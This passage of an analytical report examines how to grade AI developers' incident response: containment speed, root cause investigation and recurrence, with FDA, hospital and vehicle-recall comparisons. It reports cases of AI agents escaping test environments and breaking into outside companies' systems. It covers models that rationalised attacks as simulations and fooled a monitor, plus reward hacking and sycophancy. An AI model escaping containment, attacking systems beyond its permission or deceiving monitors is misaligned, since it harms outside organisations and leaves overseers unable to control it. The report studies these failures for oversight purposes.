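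For an AI developer's own failures, a grader could avoid most of these problems by measuring the share fixed within a set period. In the example with ten flaws, the developer had fixed 40% after 30 days and still only 40% after 100. One extremely slow repair can't change this share much, and unfixed flaws still count in the total. It would also be useful to report the age of the oldest open failure, because the 100-day share doesn't distinguish a repair that took 101 days from one that never happened.

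### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the events precisely enough to compare several time intervals.

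By 26 May, agents in OpenAI's research environment had found an unintended way onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed that an agent had internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

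The agents' activity brought down an internal software service late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found signs that agents had taken administrator-level control, and they opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by a new route.

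The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

Another alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found evidence linking the agents to the break-in, informed Hugging Face, blocked further runs of the evaluation, and cut off the test environment's outbound network access. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models involved. On 25 July it stopped training and running the model mainly responsible, and on 29 July it shut down another version it had since found.

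| Start | Stop | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July | Rebuilt service comes online, 6 July | 5 hours 26 minutes |
| Alert, 19 July | Containment, 20 July | About 1 day |
| Alert, 27 June | Containment, 20 July | 23 days |
| Internal team sees signs, about 26 May | Containment, 20 July | 55 days |

The measure that gives the shortest repair time rates OpenAI's repair as excellent, even though the repair failed. Agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and within three days of OpenAI opening the incident. The rebuild did block the route OpenAI had identified, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed, but the agents then found a separate flaw. OpenAI had fixed one flaw in five and a half hours, but agents could still get out of the test environment. Since that was the failure, a grader should time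 how long it takes to stop agents from getting out.

The one-day clock times a response that worked, but it starts six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. Nothing OpenAI did after 19 July could have prevented it. The result would still have been one day if OpenAI had missed the agents' activity for another month.

The 23-day clock includes the decision of 27 June. It is probably the fairest of the four for judging containment, because a tool had raised the alarm, responders had connected it to the right evaluation, and someone had considered stopping the run. The responders already knew that agents were using internal systems in ways OpenAI hadn't intended, although the decision may look worse in hindsight because nobody had broken into another company at the time. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

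Whether to use the 55-day clock depends on when a company counts as knowing about a failure. A team inside OpenAI saw signs in late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand how significant the communication between agents was. If the clock starts only when those leaders understand the problem, a company can score better by being bad at passing warnings to them. If it starts when any employee notices something odd, employees may become reluctant to write down their suspicions. A grader could publish both times and use the gap between them to measure how well warnings reach leaders. The European reporting rule is open to the same dispute, since its 24 hours begin when the manufacturer "becomes aware".

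### What takes hours and what takes weeks

OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs five and a half hours after the 19 July alert. Containment can be that fast because it needs no new training. OpenAI's rollback of the sycophantic ChatGPT update was also quick and needed no new training.

Changing how a model behaves takes much longer. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI planned to put more examples about unauthorized access and harm to outsiders into pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. For later training, it planned to use more reward signals that discourage unsafe behavior. It also planned to test models for such behavior, including models it never meant to release. A change to pretraining can only help models trained afterwards. In late August, more than a month after containment, OpenAI was still pausing some model work and had delayed the release of its next model,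 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

A single time to fix can't describe both containment and corrective action. Suppose Developer A contains a failure in two hours and finishes retraining its model on day 60. Developer B takes 40 days to contain the same failure and finishes retraining on day 50. If the grader measures only the time to corrective action, B ranks first, even though its users were exposed to the failure for 40 days and A's for two hours. If the grader measures only the time to containment, A ranks first, but the grade gives neither developer a reason to retrain its model. A grader therefore needs to time each step separately, starting from the first alert.

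OpenAI's plan similarly calls for severity thresholds that determine whether the company contains a problem immediately, deals with it during the current training run, or leaves it until the next one. This is sensible, since stopping a long training run over a trivial fault would be wasteful. Because a slow repair is sometimes the right decision, a grader would need to know how severe the developer judged the problem to be, and whether it made that judgment before it knew how long the repair would take.

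Containment also has to deal with whatever the failure leaves behind, for the same reason that CISA makes agencies look for intruders after patching. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in the system. Stopping the earlier agents would not have removed that material.

OpenAI is also trying to make containment faster. It is building tools that can halt a type of evaluation across the company and automatically end an evaluation if on-call staff don't respond quickly to an alert. The automatic stop would not have helped on 27 June, because staff did respond and decided to let the run continue. OpenAI's planned rules on which behaviors require escalation address that decision more directly. To judge whether they work, a grader would have to look at how long the company takes to stop a run after the first alert,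 including alerts that staff initially dismiss.

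## Whether the cause was found

A developer can fix a failure quickly but fix the wrong thing, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it closed one route out of a test environment and its agents found another. A grader therefore needs to know whether the developer found the cause of the failure and how strong the evidence for that cause is.

### What makes a cause a root cause

A root cause is a cause whose removal would have prevented the failure and would prevent others like it. A claimed root cause therefore has to pass two tests. It passes the intervention test if the failure stops when the developer removes the cause and changes nothing else. It passes the reach test if removing the cause also stops similar failures.

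Many causes pass only the intervention test. Suppose the chatbot that gave a mother the adult dose of a painkiller makes this mistake only when a parent leaves out the child's age. If she had typed "my four-year-old", she would have received the right dose, so her wording was a cause of the failure. But correcting her wording would not help the next parent who leaves out the age. The training leaflets that omitted the patient's age pass both tests, because correcting them would protect every parent.

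A chatbot's answers vary at random, so removing a cause may only make the failure rarer. If the chatbot gives the wrong dose in 4% of answers before the developer repairs the leaflets and in 1% afterwards, the leaflets accounted for about three quarters of the wrong answers. The developer still has to find what causes the rest.

It helps to separate three levels of explanation for an AI failure. The faulty behavior is what the model did wrong, here assuming that the patient was an adult. The training or engineering cause is whatever made the model behave that way, such as the leaflets. The organizational cause is whatever let the fault through, perhaps that the developer had no rule requiring a model to pass a test on children's doses before release.

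Repairs at different levels prevent different failures. Retraining on better leaflets fixes the dosing answers. Requiring every new model to pass a broad medical test might also catch problems unrelated to the leaflets, such as bad advice about pregnancy. A developer that reports only that "the model assumed the patient was an adult" has described the failure more precisely but hasn't explained it.

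One can always ask for a further cause. The developer may have skipped the test because it was in a hurry, and been in a hurry because a competitor was about to launch. It is sensible to stop at a cause that the developer could have changed and a grader could check.

A failure may also have more than one cause at the same level. In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained about what seemed to be a single decline in quality. Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes: the memory bug, the instruction to keep messages short, and a new default for how much the model reasoned before answering. Reversing only one would have left the other two in place.

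### What the FDA requires of device makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has long required manufacturers to look for causes. Until February 2026, a rule called 21 CFR 820.100 made each manufacturer have procedures for seven steps:

1. Analyze complaints, returned products, service records and other data for causes of existing and potential problems, using statistics where necessary to detect recurring ones.
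2. Investigate the cause of each problem.
3. Identify the action needed to correct the problem and stop it from recurring.
4. Verify or validate that the action works and doesn't harm the device.
5. Carry out the change and record it.
6. Tell the people responsible for quality.
7. Send the relevant information to management for review.

The manufacturer also had to document all this work and its results, so an inspector could follow a problem from the first complaint to the final check.

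On 2 February 2026, the FDA replaced these steps with the requirements of ISO 13485, an international quality standard for medical devices. The manufacturer must still review problems, determine their causes, decide whether to act, and carry out the action. It must then verify that the action hasn't made the device less safe, and review whether the action was effective. The old rule combined these last two checks in its fourth step, before the manufacturer made the change. Under the new rule, the manufacturer reviews effectiveness after acting, which is closer to a true test of whether the action worked.

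For the dosing chatbot, an effectiveness check might require no more than one wrong dose in 1,000 new questions, asked a month after the retrained model's release. The developer should set that limit before it sees the results. It should also check that the chatbot hasn't started refusing to answer adults, since that would be a new failure caused by the repair.

In most years under the old rule, FDA inspectors cited device makers most often for inadequate corrective and preventive action procedures. This doesn't prove manufacturers were worse at finding causes than at other tasks. The FDA's inspection guide told inspectors to examine these procedures even on a shortened routine visit, when they skipped some other areas. Inspectors find more problems where they look more often, just as hospitals that scanned more patients found more clots. Still, many manufacturers evidently struggled with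 the requirement even though they knew inspectors would check it.

A manufacturer can respond to a fault several times without removing its cause. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of a silicone breathing tube. In 2022 the FDA warned health care providers of reports that the tube was not ventilating patients properly. Two days later, the manufacturer issued a safety notice with new advice on what to do when a patient's airway became obstructed. It announced updated instructions in January 2024, and in July 2024 it told customers to stop using the tube. It had received 77 complaints between March 2020 and May 2024, which ranged from poor breathing to brain injury and death.

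Better advice could help a doctor respond to an obstruction, but it couldn't stop the tube from causing one. Some of the 77 complaints came before the first notice, so we can't tell from the total how many injuries happened after the advice changed. An effectiveness check would have had to compare that number with the number of tubes in use.

### How often anyone checks

The FDA uses "effectiveness check" in a narrower sense for recalls, in which a manufacturer removes or corrects a faulty device. The manufacturer checks whether customers received its notice and acted on it. A manufacturer could reach every hospital with a software update and pass this check even if the update didn't fix the fault. Not every recall requires this check.

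The FDA can audit the manufacturer's work by contacting or visiting customers, but these audits also check only whether customers received the notice and followed it. Officials told GAO that they often skip in-person audits and reviews of manufacturers' progress reports because they don't have enough staff. They prioritize the most dangerous recalls and the early stages of each recall. GAO doesn't say how many audits they skip.

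The FDA is also slow to close recalls. It aims to close them within three months of the manufacturer reporting that it has finished. GAO counted this as 90 business days, which is more than four calendar months, and 74% of recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024 still took longer, up from 51% for 2005 to 2009. The FDA took an average of 263 business days, or about a year, to close recalls in the highest-risk class.

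Manufacturers' trade associations complained to GAO that an open recall suggests an unresolved problem, even though the manufacturer may have fixed it long ago. The associations have an interest in closing recalls sooner, but they are right that the closing date is poor evidence about the manufacturer. It mostly reflects the FDA's backlog, so it would not give a grader a good measure of repair speed.

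An AI overseer could easily end up in the same position. If it promises to verify every fix but has staff to verify only a few, most fixes will go unverified, and nobody will know which ones work. It would probably do better to check a random sample thoroughly, along with every fix for a severe failure. More staff would help the FDA, but a federal hiring freeze in 2025 stopped it from filling three new recall positions. GAO recommended that the government work out how many staff the agency needs for recalls, and still lists the recommendation as open.

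### Why hospitals' investigations often disappoint

Hospitals have long looked for the causes of serious events, such as an operation on the wrong side of a patient's body. A team interviews staff, reconstructs what happened, and recommends changes. This process, called root cause analysis, has strong critics.

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) objects to the name because it encourages teams to look for a single cause when several usually combine. It also argues that the investigations are often poor and that hospitals tend to analyze incidents one at a time. A team that studies one wrong-side operation may blame a misread form, when comparing twenty such operations might have shown that the forms came from the same confusing template.

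In *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (2017), Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues reviewed 302 analyses from eight years at one academic medical institution. The most common remedy was training, at about a fifth of all those proposed, and reminding staff of existing policy made up another 15%. The same types of event kept happening despite repeated analyses. The study had no comparison group, so we can't know from it how many events would have happened without the analyses. But these remedies look weak. If a nurse knew the right procedure but made a mistake because she was tired, teaching her the procedure again won't keep another tired nurse from making the same mistake.

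An AI developer can do something very similar by adding a line to the system prompt that tells the model not to repeat the mistake. This is quick and seems to address the cause, but it leaves in place whatever made the model misbehave. OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins was a fix of this kind, although OpenAI had also found the cause and removed it from later training.

Defenders of root cause analysis reply that hospitals should keep investigating but demand stronger remedies. *RCA²*, a 2015 guide from the National Patient Safety Foundation, ranks groups of remedies by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. Under the guide, each team should recommend at least one remedy from the stronger or intermediate groups. The table gives hospital examples for each group, with possible equivalents for an AI agent that reached the internet during a test.

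| Strength | In a hospital | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | A connector that physically cannot fit the wrong tube | A test machine with no connection to the internet |
| Intermediate | A checklist, or more staff on a shift | A monitor that stops the run when the agent reaches an outside address |
| Weaker | Training, a warning label or a new policy | An instruction telling the agent to stay inside the test |

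Retraining a model is hard to place in this table. It can be stronger than retraining staff, because it changes every copy of the model at once and the model doesn't get tired. But the developer can't be sure what the model has learned. A model that behaves well on the new training examples may still misbehave in a situation that looks different. A grader should therefore base the credit for retraining on how the model performs in later tests.

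A grader also can't tell from a ranking of remedies whether the developer found the right cause. If a patient was harmed by the wrong drug, for example, a connector that can't fit the wrong tube won't prevent the same error.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

After OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it named both a training cause and an organizational cause.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of users, and more recent data. OpenAI had tested changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings signal had probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes prefer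 agreeable answers. Memory also seemed to add to it in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

This explanation is plausible, but the public evidence for it is limited. Rolling back the whole update brought back a more balanced model, so something in the update was almost certainly responsible, but the rollback doesn't show which change it was. In its account, OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to measure the difference.

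Such an experiment would have to test the changes in combination. Three changes, each either included or left out, give eight possible versions of the model. Removing one change at a time would require only three new versions, but it could mislead. If two of the changes were each enough to make the model sycophantic, removing either one alone would leave the model just as sycophantic, so neither would appear to be a cause. Training all eight versions of a large model would be expensive, but a developer could start with a smaller one.

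The organizational cause was a release process with no test for sycophancy. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, but it judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users' preference for agreeable answers may therefore have helped cause the fault and then helped the model pass its trial. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to trust its favorable results over its expert testers' doubts.

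OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative. The second promise is broader because it could stop a failure that nobody has written a test for yet. The grader could check the first by asking OpenAI to run its new sycophancy test on the withdrawn model. If that model passed, the new test would not have prevented the failure. To check the second, the grader would need to find a later case in which testers had doubts but the quantitative results looked good, and see what OpenAI decided.

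On this evidence, OpenAI deserves substantial credit for describing the organizational cause specifically, even though doing so was against its own interest. The training cause it proposed was a reasonable hypothesis, but OpenAI had not publicly tested it.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that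 built the test environment.

Anthropic also listed precautions that could have prevented the incidents or revealed them sooner. Either company could have checked every path to the internet before the tests began, monitored the runs, or read the records more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic therefore identified both an engineering cause, the misconfiguration, and an organizational cause, the missing checks.

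The misconfiguration passes the intervention test, since Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But it does badly on the reach test. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Fixing the misconfiguration would not have prevented that incident, so the model's behavior also needed explaining.

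#### The account that Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developer intends. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models stopped when it realized its target was real.

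Anthropic withdrew this explanation on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The July account had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. For the September assessment, Anthropic tested whether that belief explained what the model did.

The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions didn't change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the main cause had been a mistaken belief that the environment wasn't real, weakening that belief should have changed the model's actions more.

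They also showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to copies of Mythos 5 that had not been working on the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but it was less likely to do so when it had a task to finish. Anthropic called this biased reasoning. It also identified a second problem, recklessness, meaning a willingness to risk harm to complete the task.

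The newest model's decision to stop may have been lucky, because it usually continued the attack when the researchers reran it from points in its own incident. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, so a mistaken belief about permission probably did explain much of that model's behavior.

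*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that most closer investigations of worrying behavior have found benign explanations, and that a harmful action is not enough to show that a model is misaligned. Anthropic, however, started with a fairly benign explanation and had to revise it. Whether the first explanation is benign or alarming, changing one part of the incident's record and running the model again is more informative than reading the record.

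#### The wider search

The number of incidents also rose, from three to four. Anthropic had used an AI agent to select the records for its July review, and the agent missed some runs that also had internet access. The company found these runs in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behavior. The missed runs included the fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

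Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This makes it fairly unlikely that Anthropic missed many more incidents of the same kind, but a search that relies on Claude can share Claude's weaknesses. When Anthropic tried an existing AI monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The search was a different system, but a grader would want to know whether it had the same problem.

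#### Looking for the cause in training

"Biased reasoning" only describes the faulty behavior, so Anthropic still had to explain what produced it. The company looked for the cause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

One possible cause was that training had directly rewarded biased reasoning. Anthropic found that mild forms of it fell from about 3.4% of Mythos 5's training attempts early in this stage to 2.0% late in it. This suggests that the rewards weren't encouraging it, since they should have made it more common. But the mild forms mostly involved excuses for shortcuts, and Anthropic isn't sure how closely they relate to the severe form in the incident.

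Another possibility was that the model had learned to treat uncertain situations as simulations, because many of its training tasks were simulations. In about 0.025% of training attempts, Mythos 5 justified reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that the task was a simulation. Some of those tasks were faulty and had no legitimate solution. This behavior resembles the incident more closely, but it was rare and became rarer during training.

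Anthropic's best experiment concerned its choice, before release, between two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included a few early tasks meant to teach the model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it only if it gave up when a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible. The other version's training left these out and also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose it.

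After the incidents, the researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a larger set of these tasks. They then scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 4.1, and the copy with the extra tasks 2.8. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the original tasks was a mistake.

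The experiment is good evidence that the remedy works but weaker evidence of what caused the problem, since a remedy can work without addressing the cause. The experiment also used a broader set of tasks than the ones Anthropic had left out, so it doesn't measure how much harm the omission did. Anthropic concluded that the omission probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misbehavior, but that it had found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning.

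#### Did the newer models improve?

Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident to see how other models would behave, and counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action. It also tested how often models tried to escape a restricted environment during ordinary programming work, and scored their biased reasoning in twelve separate scenarios. The table lists five of the models, from oldest to newest.

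| Model | Severely harmful action | Tried to leave the restricted environment | Average biased reasoning (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 4.5–4.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 4.5–4.7 |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | About 4 |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 1.6 |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 on all three measures. However, they took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.7, an older model involved in one of the real incidents. Mythos 5 was unusually bad on that measure, and its successors returned to roughly the earlier level.

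The table also suggests that biased reasoning isn't the whole explanation. Opus 4.7 scored slightly worse on it than Mythos 5 but took severely harmful actions about a quarter as often. Opus 5 scored much better on it than Opus 4.7 but did more harm. If biased reasoning were the main reason some models act more harmfully than others, the two columns should rise and fall together. The scenarios were different, and Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order of the models, so this is only a reason to look for other causes, and recklessness is an obvious candidate.

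The rates in the first column are better for comparing models than for predicting how often they would harm real organizations. The newer models took severely harmful actions only when they had written, correctly, that the environment was fake. An AI system running the test was also trying to provoke bad behavior.

### Whether to credit "we do not know"

If a grader gave points only for naming a cause, developers would soon learn to name one early and stop investigating. Under that rule, Anthropic would have scored well in July, when it had a simple explanation that turned out to be wrong or at least badly incomplete. It would have scored worse in September, when it had done far more work and admitted that part of the answer was missing.

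On the other hand, a developer that received full credit for saying "we do not know" would have little reason to look for the cause. The grader could avoid both problems by giving separate marks for the investigation and the result. Anthropic would get a high mark for the investigation because it described what it had searched, published results that weakened its own earlier claims, and tested one possible remedy. It would get only partial credit for the result because the cause of the biased reasoning remained unknown and the newer models still misbehaved in about a third of runs.

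A developer that hasn't found the cause should earn the investigation mark only if it says which explanations it considered, what evidence it has against each, and what it will do next. It should also keep its containment in place, because without knowing the cause it can't be confident that any change to the model has removed the danger.

Developers could also state how confident they are in their explanations. A grader could then score them with the Brier score, a standard way to grade predictions. The penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the explanation was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose a developer thinks its explanation has a 50% chance of being right. If it claims to be 90% sure, its penalty will be 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, for an expected penalty of 0.41. If it says 50%, its penalty will be 0.25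 either way, so it does better by admitting its doubts. But this works only if somebody later finds out whether the explanation was right, which may never happen for many AI failures.

### Testing a claimed cause

A grader can test a developer's explanation instead of taking it on trust. Reproducing the failure, removing the supposed cause, and predicting new cases would all help.

A developer that can't make a failure happen again under known conditions will struggle to show that its changes make a difference. A stronger test is to add the suspected cause to a model that doesn't have the fault. Anthropic suspects that a major cause of some of its models' behavior is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards by exploiting flaws in its training tasks. It trained a version of Opus 4.8 to do this and put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. That version carried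 out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary models never did. This shows that reward hacking can produce this kind of behavior, but it doesn't prove that reward hacking caused the real incidents.

A developer can test a supposed cause with an intervention, retraining the model without the suspect data or reward signal and keeping everything else the same. It then has to run the retrained model enough times to detect the failure if it remains. If the failure used to happen in 2% of runs, 100 clean runs would be weak evidence of a repair, because an unrepaired model would produce them about 13% of the time (0.98^100). With 150 clean runs, the chance falls to about 5%. For a failure that happened once in 10,000 runs, the developer would need about 30,000 clean runs to be equally confident.

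A developer can test whether its explanation applies beyond the original failure by predicting, before looking, where else the cause should have produced failures and where it should not have. If the thumbs signal made GPT-4o sycophantic, other models trained with the same signal should flatter users more than similar models trained without it. The developer could name those models in advance, and someone else could test them. Correct predictions would be much stronger evidence for the explanation than its fit with the failure it was invented to explain.

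Outsiders need a lot of access to run such tests. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behavior. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see what changes. It wants investigators to ask whether the developer's planned countermeasures address the root cause.

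METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts. Anthropic has given METR access to its transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend. A grader could likewise record the developer's first explanation as provisional and wait some months before grading whether the developer found the cause. A developer that corrected its explanation in the meantime would then not be marked down for publishing early.

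## Whether the failure comes back

A failure can recur even when the developer found the right cause. A recurrence is the return of the same kind of failure after the developer declared it fixed. It can happen because the fix never reached some copies of the product, or because the fix reached them and didn't work. The fix may also have stopped the reported failure but not a close variant, or the organization may have repaired a mistake in one place and then repeated it in another. A grader should distinguish these cases because the developer may be more responsible for some than for others. A carmaker can't force an owner to answer a recall notice, for example, but it is responsible if the replacement part is faulty too.

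### Copies that never got the fix

Vehicle recalls provide the best public numbers on how far a fix spreads. In the United States, a recall starts when a manufacturer or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard. According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), the manufacturer then files a report that identifies the vehicles, describes the danger and explains how it will offer a free remedy. Within 60 days it must write to the owners. If the remedy isn't ready by then, it sends an interim notice and writes again when the remedy is available. It then tells NHTSA how many vehicles it has repaired, every quarter for two years and once a year for three more.

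NHTSA uses these reports to calculate a completion rate:

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise out of reach)

"Remedied" includes vehicles that a dealer inspected and found not to need the repair. Manufacturers supply every number in the formula, and NHTSA can't verify how many vehicles they repaired or how many they properly subtracted.

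By the fifth quarterly report, more than a year after a free repair became available, major manufacturers had remedied about 61% of the vehicles recalled from 2010 to 2022. The annual figure ranged from 52% in 2015 to 69% in 2022. In the figures for 2018 to 2022, the rate was much lower for older vehicles.

| Age of the oldest vehicle in the recall | Vehicles remedied by the fifth quarter |
|---|---|
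| 0–3 years | 84.1% |
| 4–9 years | 62.6% |
| 10 years or more | 34.2% |

NHTSA suggests that newer cars keep going back to dealers for warranty work, while older ones change hands and dealers lose track of the owners. Delay also seems to reduce repairs. When manufacturers offered a remedy within 60 days of reporting the defect, they repaired about 67% of vehicles, compared with about 45% when the remedy took more than a year. NHTSA has no data on owners' circumstances or on how dangerous they thought the defect was, so it can't say how much each factor contributes. GAO recommended that NHTSA plan regular research into what leads owners to get repairs, and lists the recommendation as open.

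These differences make it easy to misjudge a manufacturer. Suppose two carmakers both match the table's completion rate for every age group. If the first has 80% of its recalled vehicles in the youngest group and 10% in each of the others, its overall completion rate will be 77%. If the second has 20% in the youngest group, 30% in the middle and 50% in the oldest, its rate will be 53%. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* warns against comparing manufacturers at all, because parts shortages also affect the numbers. That seems too cautious for a grader, since a manufacturer has some control over how soon it has parts, but the grader should at least compare recalls of similarly aged vehicles.

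The recalls of Takata airbags had nearly every one of these problems. The airbags could explode and throw metal fragments at people in the car. Many carmakers had installed them, some of the cars were up to 20 years old, and there weren't enough replacement parts. By the fifth quarter, Mercedes-Benz had repaired only 12.2% of the vehicles in its Takata recalls, compared with 70.2% in its other recalls. Honda's gap was much smaller, so a gap that large wasn't inevitable. NHTSA took over the scheduling and sent scarce parts first to the riskiest cars, meaning older cars and those in hot, humid places. Completion rates have improved a lot since 2018, and NHTSA credits that program along with more outreach and incentives for owners. Still, the most dangerous cars were among the hardest to reach. The cars that remained unrepaired were mostly old, with an average model year of 2007.

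AI developers distribute fixes in three different ways. When a chatbot runs on the developer's own computers, a fix reaches every user on the first day.

Many developers also keep older versions of a model available to business customers, who don't want a product they have tested to change. A fix in the newest version doesn't help customers still using an older one. Old cars pose a similar problem, but an AI developer knows exactly who is using its old versions and how much, and can shut them down. It therefore has a much weaker excuse than Mercedes-Benz for leaving them unrepaired. A grader could ask what share of all use is still on versions with the fault, and when the developer plans to retire them.

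Downloadable models are the worst case. The developer can't replace the copies on other people's machines, and it usually doesn't know how many there are or who has them, whereas a car manufacturer can at least write to owners. Users may also have modified their copies and passed them on. The completion rate therefore has no reliable denominator, and the developer can dependably fix a serious flaw only before release.

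Whether a failure returns depends on how far the fix spreads and how well it works. If a fix reaches a share *r* of all use and prevents a share *w* of the failures there, the share of failures that remains is 1 − *r* × *w*. A perfect fix that reaches 61% of use leaves 39% of the failures, while a fix that reaches all use but prevents only half the failures leaves 50%.

### Fixes that did not work

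A manufacturer can report that it has completed nearly all of a recall while its regulator doubts that the remedy works. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million vehicles with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Tesla acknowledged in its defect report that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it disagreed with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024).

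Tesla sent the remedy as an over-the-air software update, so no owner had to visit a dealer. Tesla had counted 90% of the vehicles as remedied by the end of March 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025 (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026), a share that almost no ordinary recall reaches.

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of vehicles that already had the update. It also notes that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and that a driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had meanwhile released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns without making them part of the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why.

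The 20 crashes are weak evidence by themselves. With some two million vehicles on the road, there would probably be some crashes even after a good fix, and the count is hard to interpret without knowing how far people drove on Autopilot before and after the update. NHTSA's own tests are stronger evidence because they compare the cars directly and don't depend on how many crashes people reported. The agency couldn't find any difference in when the car began to warn the driver before and after the update, at least with the camera obscured, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The completion rate has much the same weakness as the FDA's effectiveness checks for recalls, since it only counted cars that had received the software.

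#### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is a closer precedent for AI developers because it owns all the vehicles involved and updates them itself. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that some of its cars stopped, or started to, and then drove on while the bus was still signaling.

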